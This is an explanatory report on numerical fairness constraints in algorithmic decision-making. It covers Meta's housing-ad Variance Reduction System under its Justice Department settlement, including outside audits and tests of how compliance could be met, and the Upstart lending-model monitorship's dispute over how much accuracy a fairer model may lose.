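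Some states are moving the other way. In September 2026 state attorneys general issued guidance defending the doctrine, and since January an Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Colorado's broader 2024 law required firms that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The legislature postponed that law and then, in 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189. The 2024 law set no ratio or tolerance to define how large a gap was too large.

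## Meta's housing advertisements: a constraint written in numbers

In January 2023 the US Justice Department and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed on a numerical limit on how far the audience for a housing advertisement could differ in sex and race from the people eligible to see it, and on the share of advertisements that had to stay within that limit. Meta met the targets. Researchers who ran their own advertisements found that the racial gaps had narrowed, but that advertisers reached fewer people for the same money.

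### From a complaint to a settlement

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook in 2018, and the Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022. It objected to both the tools that let advertisers choose an audience and the algorithms that then decided who in that audience saw the advertisement. The Justice Department called the case its first to challenge algorithmic bias under the Act.

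Since 2019, under a settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook had offered housing advertisers no targeting options related to protected characteristics. This limited the inputs, like the European ban on pricing insurance by sex, and left a similar gap. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw an advertisement, even if the advertiser could not select by gender, age or postcode.

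The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) therefore added a limit on results. Meta denied any wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also promised to build a Variance Reduction System, which would make the audience that saw a housing advertisement more similar in sex and estimated race to the audience eligible to see it.

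The parties left the size of the permitted gap to be agreed later. If they agreed, the settlement would last four years; otherwise it would lapse and the case would reopen. During the negotiations, Meta reported monthly on the system's performance. Final targets such as 91.7% and 56.8% look like estimates of what the system could achieve, not judgements about how much inequality is acceptable. A regulator has good reason to avoid a limit that nobody can meet, but a regulator that relies on the firm's own tests may end up with a limit the firm can easily meet.

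### How the settlement defines variance

An *impression* is one display of an advertisement to one user. The *eligible audience* for an advertisement is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Each user counts in proportion to the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days.

*Variance* is the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience, weighted in this way, and its share of the advertisement's impressions. For sex, the formula is

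½ × (|men's eligible share − men's delivered share| + |women's eligible share − women's delivered share|).

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Statisticians use "variance" for something else, and would call this measure the earth mover's distance. For race, the formula adds up the differences for African American, Hispanic, white and other users, and again halves the total.

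This is a form of demographic parity, because it considers who sees the advertisement and not who would make a good tenant. Its tolerance is looser than the four-fifths rule in some cases. With two equal groups, a variance of 5% gives an impact ratio of 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, but a variance of 10% gives 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, which fails it. The difference is larger for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the eligible audience and never sees the advertisement, the variance is still only 10%, because only a tenth of the impressions would have to move.

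The settlement also measures sex and race separately. Suppose black men, black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and an advertisement is shown only to black men and white women, in equal numbers. The variances for sex and race are both zero, although no black woman has seen the advertisement. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the civil-rights group Upturn, criticises the system for ignoring such combinations, and for covering race and gender but not disability or national origin.

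The other half of the target is *coverage*, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within a limit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out coverage targets in a letter to the court, and they rose in three steps during 2023. The table shows the final targets and Meta's results in two later Guidehouse reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, the first issued in March 2024 and the second in October.

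| Advertisements | Variance limit | Target coverage | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
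| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Some slack makes sense because the makeup of a small audience varies by chance. If Meta showed an advertisement 300 times at random to an audience that was half women, the variance by sex would exceed 5% about one time in twelve. With 1,000 impressions, that would almost never happen. But chance explains little of the slack on race. Up to 19% of the larger advertisements may exceed the 10% limit, and the targets do not restrict by how much, so an advertisement shown only to white users counts the same as one with a variance of 11%.

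### Meeting the target through the auction

Each time Meta has space to show a user an advertisement, it runs an auction among those competing for that user. The winner is the one with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's models determine all three quantities. If an algorithm predicts that women will click on an advertisement more often than men, it will tend to show the advertisement to more women, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everybody.

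The Variance Reduction System changes the bid. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score worth 5 cents, for a total value of 25 cents. It loses to a rival worth 27 cents. If the system raises the bid by 20%, the total value becomes 29 cents and the housing advertisement wins. The system can also lower a bid, so that the advertisement loses auctions for users in a group that has already seen it too often.

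The system works by repeated correction, like the adjustable multipliers in the credit-score section. Once enough people have seen the advertisement, it measures the variance, adjusts the bids and measures again. The part that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. It can therefore help a group only so far as the summary correlates with membership of that group.

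Measuring the variance still requires data on sex and race. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes with a standard statistical method. It then adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

### What the reviewer could check

The settlement required an outside reviewer to verify the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the consultancy Guidehouse, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. If Guidehouse could not confirm compliance, Meta had to explain the failure and its plan to fix it. After two failures in a row, the parties could begin a dispute procedure that might end in court.

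For each housing advertisement, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of impressions by group for the eligible and actual audiences. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these totals, and its results matched Meta's exactly on every target. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals, which Guidehouse had to take from Meta.

Guidehouse did not have data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on an invented population of users and advertisements. It found that Meta's samples of the eligible audience were consistent with random selection. Coverage also depended on the minimum probability the method required before assigning someone a race. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because it is standard practice.

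Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample that should contain about 6,000 users, but the reviews found that in late 2023 roughly a tenth of the samples contained less than three quarters of the number requested. Guidehouse calculated that the shortfall might have inflated coverage, but by less than the margins by which Meta had beaten its targets. The smallest margin was 1.2 percentage points, for race at the 10% limit.

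Guidehouse received no information about what the advertisements cost and did not run its own test advertisements. Its job was to verify compliance with the agreed numbers, not to judge whether those numbers were the right ones, and it appears to have done that job carefully.

### Complying without helping anyone

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) show that Meta could meet the settlement's terms without giving more people a chance to see a housing advertisement.

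One reason is that the terms count impressions, not people. If 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, each sex accounts for 100 impressions. When the eligible audience is evenly split between the sexes, the advertisement's variance is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring *reach*, the number of different people who see an advertisement.

The terms also permit levelling down. Suppose the eligible audience is half women and half men, and 600 women and 400 men each see an advertisement once. Meta could bring the variance from 10% to zero by showing it to 600 of each, 500 of each or 400 of each. All three outcomes satisfy the settlement equally because variance depends only on the proportions of women and men.

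The coverage rule is the most obvious part to game, because it gives an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Meta could apply the system to small campaigns and leave the largest among those allowed to miss the limit. To estimate how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues took about 33,000 political advertisements that ran in the US in 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions between them. Most were small and a few were very large. If a platform left out the largest 19%, the share that the 10% limit on race allows, 78.9% of impressions would escape the limit, compared with about 19% if it left out advertisements at random. Under the 5% limit, which 39% of advertisements may miss, leaving out the largest would exempt 90.3% of impressions.

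These figures show what the rule allows, not what Meta did, and they assume that housing advertisements vary in size as much as political ones. Guidehouse's results are slightly reassuring. In both periods, coverage was higher for advertisements with over 1,000 impressions than for all those with at least 300, whereas we would expect it to be lower if Meta were neglecting all but the smallest. But larger advertisements also vary less by chance, and the top category includes both campaigns with 2,000 impressions and campaigns with two million. A reviewer could find out whether Meta neglects larger campaigns by reporting coverage separately for several sizes, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

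### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platform and ran each one twice, with the system and without it. They switched it on by labelling the advertisement as housing. Meta may reject real housing advertisements that lack this label, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The hair product and golf advertisements were likely to attract one race and sex more than the others, which would make any effect of the system easier to see.

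They drew their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, in lists of 30,000 people with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advertisement. The researchers therefore listed only black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others, so that a viewer's location revealed their race. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Six advertisements, each tested by race and by sex on three audiences, made 36 pairs.

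Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct. The researchers had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up by averaging the results of advertisements that ran with the system on. This makes the system look somewhat better, since it is judged against its own average. But the estimate, 42% black and 58% white, is close to the 43% and 57% they found when they checked which people on their lists had accounts Meta could match, so the improvement seems real.

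Advertisements run with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches about a tenth fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11%.

Without the system, the advertisement for the hair product went disproportionately to black users and to women. In four of its six tests, both groups in the comparison saw less of it once the system was on. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it, without a matching gain for the other. This is levelling down, though the evidence comes from six tests of an advertisement that was not for housing. Imana and colleagues also corrected an error in their original figures for men, but the correction did not change their conclusions. The two versions of each advertisement ran on different audiences, to keep them from bidding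 against each other, so rival advertisers may account for some of the difference in any one pair.

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that October that Meta had also extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the US. Meta had made no commitment to the government about coverage in those two markets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advertisement again under the job and credit labels. As housing, it had gone to an audience that was 43–44% black. As a job or credit advertisement, it went to one that was 55–60% black, not far from the 60–65% without the system, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta used the same name for the system in all three markets, but the clear improvement was in housing, where it had to answer to a court. This is only one advertisement on three audiences, but it supports the idea that the agreed number had some effect.

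### A cheaper way to comply

Imana and colleagues used a much simpler method to test whether the constraint made the loss of reach unavoidable, as demographic parity makes a lender give up some accuracy. They divided the $20 equally among black men, black women, white men and white women, ran a separate $5 campaign for each, and compared the results with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system, again in 36 tests. In the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more people in each group, black and white, male and female, at a lower cost per person.

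One plausible reason is that each small campaign can bid for the cheapest viewers in its group, while Meta's system has to pay extra to win particular users or hold back from users it could have reached cheaply. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that much of the loss came from how Meta chose to comply.

The method needs more work before it could serve as a replacement. Imana and colleagues point out that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, so a platform would still have to check the variance. Dividing a budget among many combinations of characteristics would also be difficult. The method requires sorting users by race and sex, which the settlement prevents housing advertisers from doing through Meta's targeting options, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes. The method works well because it uses group membership openly, as separate cut-offs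 for each group do in lending, and it might face similar legal objections.

### What the target left out

Meta could comply while reaching fewer people, even without intending to game the target, because the target covered neither reach nor cost. Within the limit, a firm pursues its own aims. A lender that wants accurate decisions has its own reason to approve people who will repay, but Meta has less reason to maintain reach. An advertiser with a $20 budget spends about $20 whether the advertisement reaches 1,000 people or 900, so Meta loses little revenue in the short run. Advertisers might notice and go elsewhere, but Meta does not tell them how the system changes their bids or what that costs them.

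This suggests that a regulator writing such a constraint should protect the quantities that matter to the people concerned and that the firm has no reason of its own to maintain. For housing advertisements, that means the number of people reached in each group. Imana and colleagues propose a rule that the system must not reduce an advertisement's total impressions, but an advertiser could meet it by showing the advertisement to the same people more often. A minimum for reach would be better, and would resemble the minimum approval rates in the section on constant predictors. Someone would have to pay for the extra impressions, and Imana and colleagues suggest that the platform could share the cost.

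Ebadolahi goes further and asks that regulators set goals independently of past delivery. The settlement's baseline does not meet this condition, because it weights people by the advertisements they saw in the previous 30 days. If Meta has been showing women fewer advertisements than men, women count for less in the eligible audience, and a housing advertisement can favour men and still have zero variance. The weighting has a practical reason, since people who rarely use Facebook are hard to reach there. But a regulator that wants people to have an equal chance of seeing a flat to rent should at least compare the weighted baseline with a simple count of people.

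Each added requirement makes the system harder to build and audit, and may reduce what the platform can do for its users and advertisers. The case for adding a requirement on reach is still strong, because Meta already reports reach to every advertiser and because reach fell in the experiments.

### After June 2026

The settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced an extension, an early end or a replacement. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case still listed October 2024 as the date of the latest Guidehouse report, although reviews were due every four months. Austin had promised in December 2023 that Meta would post the reports as they appeared, but by July 2026 Meta had added nothing to the page where he made that promise.

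Ebadolahi described the system as in use in June 2025, but it is unclear whether Meta still runs it. Meta's rules for advertisers, *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still require housing advertisers to declare their campaigns. These advertisers cannot choose an audience by sex, and they have to include everyone within at least 15 miles of any place they select in the US. The rules do not mention the Variance Reduction System, but this is weak evidence that Meta has dropped it, because the system never required advertisers to do anything beyond declaring the campaign.

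The limits on inputs are still in force and public, but it is unclear whether the limit on results still exists. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations ended with the settlement, so in principle the government could bring a new case about Meta's later conduct. That is unlikely while federal agencies are abandoning disparate-impact claims. An outsider could still find out whether the system is running, because the paired tests need only an ordinary advertising account and a list of voters. At $20 an advertisement, all 36 pairs would cost $1,440.

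## Upstart's lending model: how much accuracy a fairer model may lose

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how large the gap between groups could be, but left open how much accuracy Meta would lose by staying within that limit. When civil-rights groups challenged the lending model of Upstart, an American company, in 2020, nobody set a limit on the gap. Upstart and its monitor instead argued about how much accuracy the company should give up for a fairer model, and they still disagreed after more than three years.

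### A private agreement

Upstart runs an online platform for consumer loans funded by banks and investors. Its machine-learning models predict how each applicant will repay, and these predictions help determine who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Besides credit records, the models use information about education, such as the average earnings of graduates from the applicant's college.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that applicants from colleges serving mainly black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but after talks it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The contract of 1 December 2020 (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) required the monitor to test whether the model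 had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if it did, to look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning another practice that serves the same business need with a smaller disparity.

These questions come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as lawyers then understood it, and follow the same three steps as a legal claim over a hiring test. But no court or agency supervised the work. Upstart paid for it voluntarily, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024), and could reject the monitor's recommendations.

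Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by average admission-test scores and used graduates' earnings instead. It also adjusted the earnings figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group, so that on average these colleges counted the same as the rest. The monitor therefore tested the revised model and did not find out whether the old version would have done worse.

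### A trigger at 0.90

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know an applicant's race, so the monitor used estimates from surnames and addresses. Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' in the first quarter of 2021 and was still below that level a year later. Women and, in the later data, Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but still more than 90% as high.

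An impact ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for a fairer model if the disparity was too large to be due to chance. If the search had found nothing suitable, Upstart could have kept using its existing model, even with a ratio of 0.85 or 0.60. This requirement is much weaker than a constraint that forbids ratios below 0.90.

The trigger was stricter than the four-fifths rule because, as Relman Colfax explained in 2021, a modeller can change the inputs of an automated lending model and measure the effect on both disparity and performance, whereas the effect of a different hiring test is much harder to know. A threshold also makes it easier to help the group that is furthest behind. In the monitor's hypothetical, an alternative model raises the ratio for black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any worsening would block this model,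 but a rule that ignores ratios above 0.90 allows it.

The monitor's team built a copy of Upstart's core model and tried many combinations of its input variables, leaving some out and retuning the model each time. It would recommend an alternative only under these conditions:

- The alternative does not perform meaningfully worse than the existing model, which the monitor called the baseline.
- It passes the checks that any new lending model has to pass.
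- It creates no significant new disparity for another protected group, and does not worsen a significant existing one.
- It does not become meaningfully less accurate for another protected group.

The last condition guards against a problem that Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, think fair-lending law has neglected. A lender with little data on one group can equalise approval rates by guessing, as described in the first section. Better data would prevent this, but might widen the gap in approval rates.

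The parties came to agree on every condition except the first, because they could not settle what "meaningfully worse" meant.

### Two ways to compare two models

Upstart scores its models with a single confidential error measure that covers both defaults and early repayment, which cuts the interest investors receive. To calculate it, the company splits its past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until it has tested on every part, then averages the errors.

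In the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor proposed accepting a fairer model if its average error was within 10 points of the baseline's. Using five parts of the data, the monitor had calculated that the baseline's average error had a standard error of 10 points, so a fresh set of loans would give an average within 10 points of the reported one about 68% of the time.

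Upstart trained and tested both models on the same parts of the data, took the difference in error each time, and checked whether the average difference was distinguishable from zero. If the fairer model was measurably less accurate, Upstart would not adopt it.

The two methods can give opposite answers from the same data, as these invented figures show.

| Part of the data | Baseline's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
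|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 504 | 4 |
| 4 | 510 | 517 | 7 |
| 5 | 530 | 534 | 4 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The baseline's average error has a standard error of 10, so the monitor would accept anything up to 510, and the fairer model passes. But the average difference between the two models' errors is 5, with a standard error of only 0.6, so the fairer model is almost certainly a little worse, and Upstart would reject it. The baseline's errors vary so much because some parts of the data are harder to predict than others. This is true for both models, so the variation mostly cancels out when one model's error is subtracted from the other's.

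Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. Using the baseline did not mean that Upstart had implicitly accepted any performance within the baseline's likely range, as the monitor claimed it did. Someone who buys a fund that earns 5% a year on average, and between 3% and 7% in most years, has not agreed to an average of 4%. The loss the monitor would tolerate also depends partly on how many tests a lender runs, because its range shrinks as testing increases. With 15 results instead of five, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points.

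The monitor's better argument is that a difference in accuracy can be real and still too small to matter. A lender with enough data can detect very small differences, and Upstart already ignores some of them, since it typically updates its model only if the new one is at least one point better. This suggests that a fairer model that is up to one point worse should be acceptable to Upstart, but it does not justify a loss of 10 points.

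The law also did not settle how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Guidance for bank examiners referred to an "approximately equally effective" alternative, and some courts required an "equally effective" one. Relman Colfax thought a court was likely enough to accept its approach that Upstart should follow it, but conceded that a court could side with Upstart.

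Some lenders accept a fairer model if a standard accuracy measure falls by no more than 5%, because they would not rebuild a model over a fall of that size. Upstart replied that it can give up less accuracy than a bank can, because it sells accurate predictions to outside investors, who can take their money elsewhere.

### Two candidate models

The monitor examined two alternatives closely, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares each with the baseline.

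| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Higher for black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Applicants who accept a loan | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |
| Their expected annual return | Down 0.45 percentage points | Down 1.27 percentage points |

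Upstart earns a fee on each loan a customer accepts, so either model would have directly raised its revenue. Its partners would have borne the losses, and Upstart was concerned that they would then fund fewer loans.

These estimates probably overstate the partners' losses, because they are calculated as if the baseline's predictions were exactly right, so any model with different predictions appears to misprice loans. When the monitor checked the three models against earlier borrowers, all three predicted too many defaults, Model 4 by the smallest margin. The estimates also leave out the income from people the baseline refuses who would have repaid.

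Two further tests favoured Model 2. It predicted default essentially as well as the baseline, which suggests that its extra error came mostly from predicting early repayment. This weakens an argument made by Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, who told American Banker that people who had lived through the subprime mortgage crisis remembered what happens when lenders stop caring whether borrowers can repay. That concern is serious for Model 4, which would have missed more future defaulters, but it hardly applies to Model 2.

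The other test used a baseline and a fairer alternative, both trained on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the baseline on two of five parts of the data. Relman Colfax interpreted these results cautiously because the models were simpler than Upstart's, the data contained only loans that Upstart had approved, and the team had chosen the alternative's variables using data that included the 2019 loans, which could have favoured the alternative.

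On these figures, Model 2 would have given more people loans at a modest cost to investors, possibly almost none. The monitor would probably have recommended it, but Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future versions instead. Model 4 fell outside the 10-point range anyway.

### The impasse

According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted the 0.90 trigger and every condition except the 10-point range. The company also developed its own search method, which uses a second model to look for disparities in the first and feed them back during training. Citing the cost, it planned to use this method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80 and to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart maintained that its stricter standard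 could still produce substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify this. In a statement included in Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), Hoopes wrote that the company's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's.

Relman Colfax warned that lenders would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model if they required it to perform as well as the baseline. The baseline has already been tuned to score as well as possible on one measure, so a model chosen partly for fairness usually scores at least slightly worse. A lender could then run an elaborate search for fairer models before every update without ever adopting one, and the testing would become "window-dressing".

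This warning seems right about a standard of exactly equal performance. But it does not show that 10 points is the right allowance, and the firm accepted that there was no single correct answer. A better rule might base the allowance on how much a loss of accuracy would harm the lender and its customers. For Upstart, that could mean limiting the fall in partners' expected return, which the monitor had already begun to estimate.

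### The problem turned round

In the earlier sections, a regulator limits the gap between groups, and the lender makes its model as accurate as it can within that limit. The monitor and Upstart were solving the reverse problem, which is to make the gap as small as possible without losing more than a certain amount of accuracy.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, wrote down both versions for a classifier that learns from past data:

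- **Limit on unfairness:** minimise prediction error, subject to unfairness of at most c.
- **Floor on accuracy:** minimise unfairness, subject to error of at most (1 + γ) × the lowest achievable error.

They tied the accuracy floor to the business-necessity defence, under which an employer may justify some disparity by its need for good performance, but must cause no more disparity than that need requires. The number γ (gamma) is the extra error allowed, as a share of the lowest achievable error. Upstart in effect wanted γ = 0, allowing only losses too small to detect, while the monitor wanted a larger γ.

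In a test on 41,188 bank customers, the classifiers with a limit on unfairness met it only by withdrawing favourable predictions from the better-off group, which is known as levelling down. Zafar and his co-authors therefore wrote a third version, in which nobody in the better-off group could lose a favourable prediction. It gave more people in both groups a favourable prediction, but was less accurate at the same impact ratio.

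A limit on the gap in approval rates and a floor on accuracy lead to the same lending rule if they are set to match. For the 200 loan applicants, the highest accuracy a lender can reach with a gap of at most 10 points is 75.5%, and the smallest gap it can reach with an accuracy of at least 75.5% is 10 points. The multiplier of 0.1 converts one number into the other.

They stop matching when the applicants change. If people in group B's bottom band repay 45% of the time instead of 20%, as in an earlier example, closing a point of the gap reduces accuracy by half as much.

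| Requirement | Original applicants | Group B's bottom band repays more often |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gap of 30, accuracy 77.5% | Gap of 30, accuracy 71.25% |
| Gap of at most 10 points | Gap of 10, accuracy 75.5% | Gap of 10, accuracy 70.25% |
| At most 1 point less accurate than the best rule | Gap of 20, accuracy 76.5% | Gap of 10, accuracy 70.25% |

A floor on accuracy fixes the most the lender can lose, but applicants do not know how large a gap will remain.

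An accuracy floor can also be too loose to determine a single rule. If the lender with the original applicants only has to be right 70% of the time, many different rules can close the gap completely, and some are less accurate than the 74.5% it could achieve. A regulator using a floor should also require the lender to choose the most accurate among equally fair rules.

The choice between the two versions also determines who can reject a rule. A limit on the gap lets the regulator reject any rule that is too unequal, however accurate, while an accuracy floor lets the lender reject any rule that loses too much accuracy, however fair. If the lender may set the floor at zero loss, fairness matters only when choosing between equally accurate rules.

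The lender gains further control if it chooses how to measure accuracy. Model 2 was worse than the baseline on Upstart's combined measure of default and early repayment, but it might have passed even Upstart's test if the measure had been default alone. A lender has reason to count early repayment, because investors lose money by it. But a regulator who debates only how much accuracy a model may lose will miss the effect of choosing the measure.

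An accuracy floor is also harder to enforce than a limit on the gap. To check that a lender has found the fairest model above the floor, an outsider has to search for a fairer one. Relman Colfax could do that only because Upstart gave it access to its data and modelling techniques. Even then, the safeguards for confidential information made the testing much slower than a company's internal tests. The lender also has little reason to search hard, because it may not care about the gap it has to minimise.

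The floor can never force a lender to accept a ruinous loss, which makes it easier for a firm to agree to. Upstart probably would not have volunteered for a monitorship that could have imposed a hard limit of 0.90. The constraint with a threshold, from the section on insurance, in effect combines the floor and the hard limit.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

Everything so far assumes that a fairer model is less accurate. For the 200 applicants this follows from arithmetic, because the lender already uses the best possible rule. Real lenders do not know that rule, and many models may come equally close to it.

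Developers can often build many models that predict equally well overall but treat individuals and groups differently, which Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called model multiplicity in a 2022 paper. A firm may therefore be able to choose a fairer model without losing accuracy. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported in 2021 that, in several public-policy projects, they could greatly reduce disparities with a negligible loss of accuracy. The projects selected a limited number of people or cases for help, and the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each group after training the model. American lenders generally cannot do that, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to treat applicants differently by race or sex.

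*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on a much larger scale, from American property taxes. County officials estimate what each home is worth and tax it in proportion. They tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a higher share of their home's value in tax. The researchers compared official valuations with sale prices for 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. They measured accuracy by the average percentage error, and fairness by how evenly the tax fell on cheap and expensive homes. By one standard measure, 98% of counties taxed cheap homes more heavily.

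They ran two experiments.

1. In 2,059 counties, they trained one model on three features of each home and another on all the features available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties. Both improved in 907 of them.
2. In 1,619 counties, they added census data about the neighbourhood to the existing official valuations. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229, and in the other nine one improved at the expense of the other.

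Poor data explain both problems. An official who knows little about a home will guess a value near the local average, which is too high for a cheap home and too low for an expensive one. Better information corrects both errors.

This is strong evidence about property taxes, but it only partly applies to lending. For property taxes, fairness means that errors do not fall more heavily on the owners of cheap homes, so a perfect valuation would be perfectly fair. A perfectly informed lender would still violate demographic parity among the 200 applicants, so better data help much more with equal opportunity than with demographic parity.

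The counties also had a lot of room to improve. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used the regression-based valuation models that researchers recommend. Smith and her co-authors accept that trade-offs may be more common where officials already work near the limit of what is possible. Even in property tax, greater accuracy does not guarantee fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, successful appeals corrected real errors in valuations, but mostly for the rich, since owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

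The experiments and the monitorship also differed in the information the models used. Smith and her co-authors gave their models more information and found that fairness rose along with accuracy. The monitor looked for a smaller disparity while keeping Upstart's information the same or removing some of it. Most of the alternatives it produced were either more than 20 points worse than the baseline or no fairer than the others, as we would expect if the baseline was already close to the best those data allow. Relman Colfax wrote that, in its experience, a loss of accuracy is common, despite the research questioning whether it is inevitable.

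Upstart's own comparison with older methods fits this explanation. The company told American Banker that its model approved 116% more black applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 36% lower. If so, replacing a crude model with a good one improved both accuracy and fairness, but this does not show that the good model could become fairer without losing accuracy. Regulators could therefore ask lenders with crude models to use better data first, and expect other lenders to lose some accuracy when they make their models fairer.

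### Regulation B in late 2026

The legal basis for the monitor's work has since changed. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice with unequal results, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule, effective 21 July, that removes the test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

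According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervising lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Under the new regulation, a lender still may not use race, or a close stand-in for it, in its decisions. But the regulation no longer gives a lender a reason to look for a fairer model when its impact ratio is below 0.90, or below 0.60. It therefore sets neither a limit on the gap nor an accuracy floor.

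The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer credit on better terms to disadvantaged groups and can narrow a gap without changes to a lender's main model. Upstart had proposed one during the impasse, with lower interest rates for applicants identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups decided they could not endorse it.

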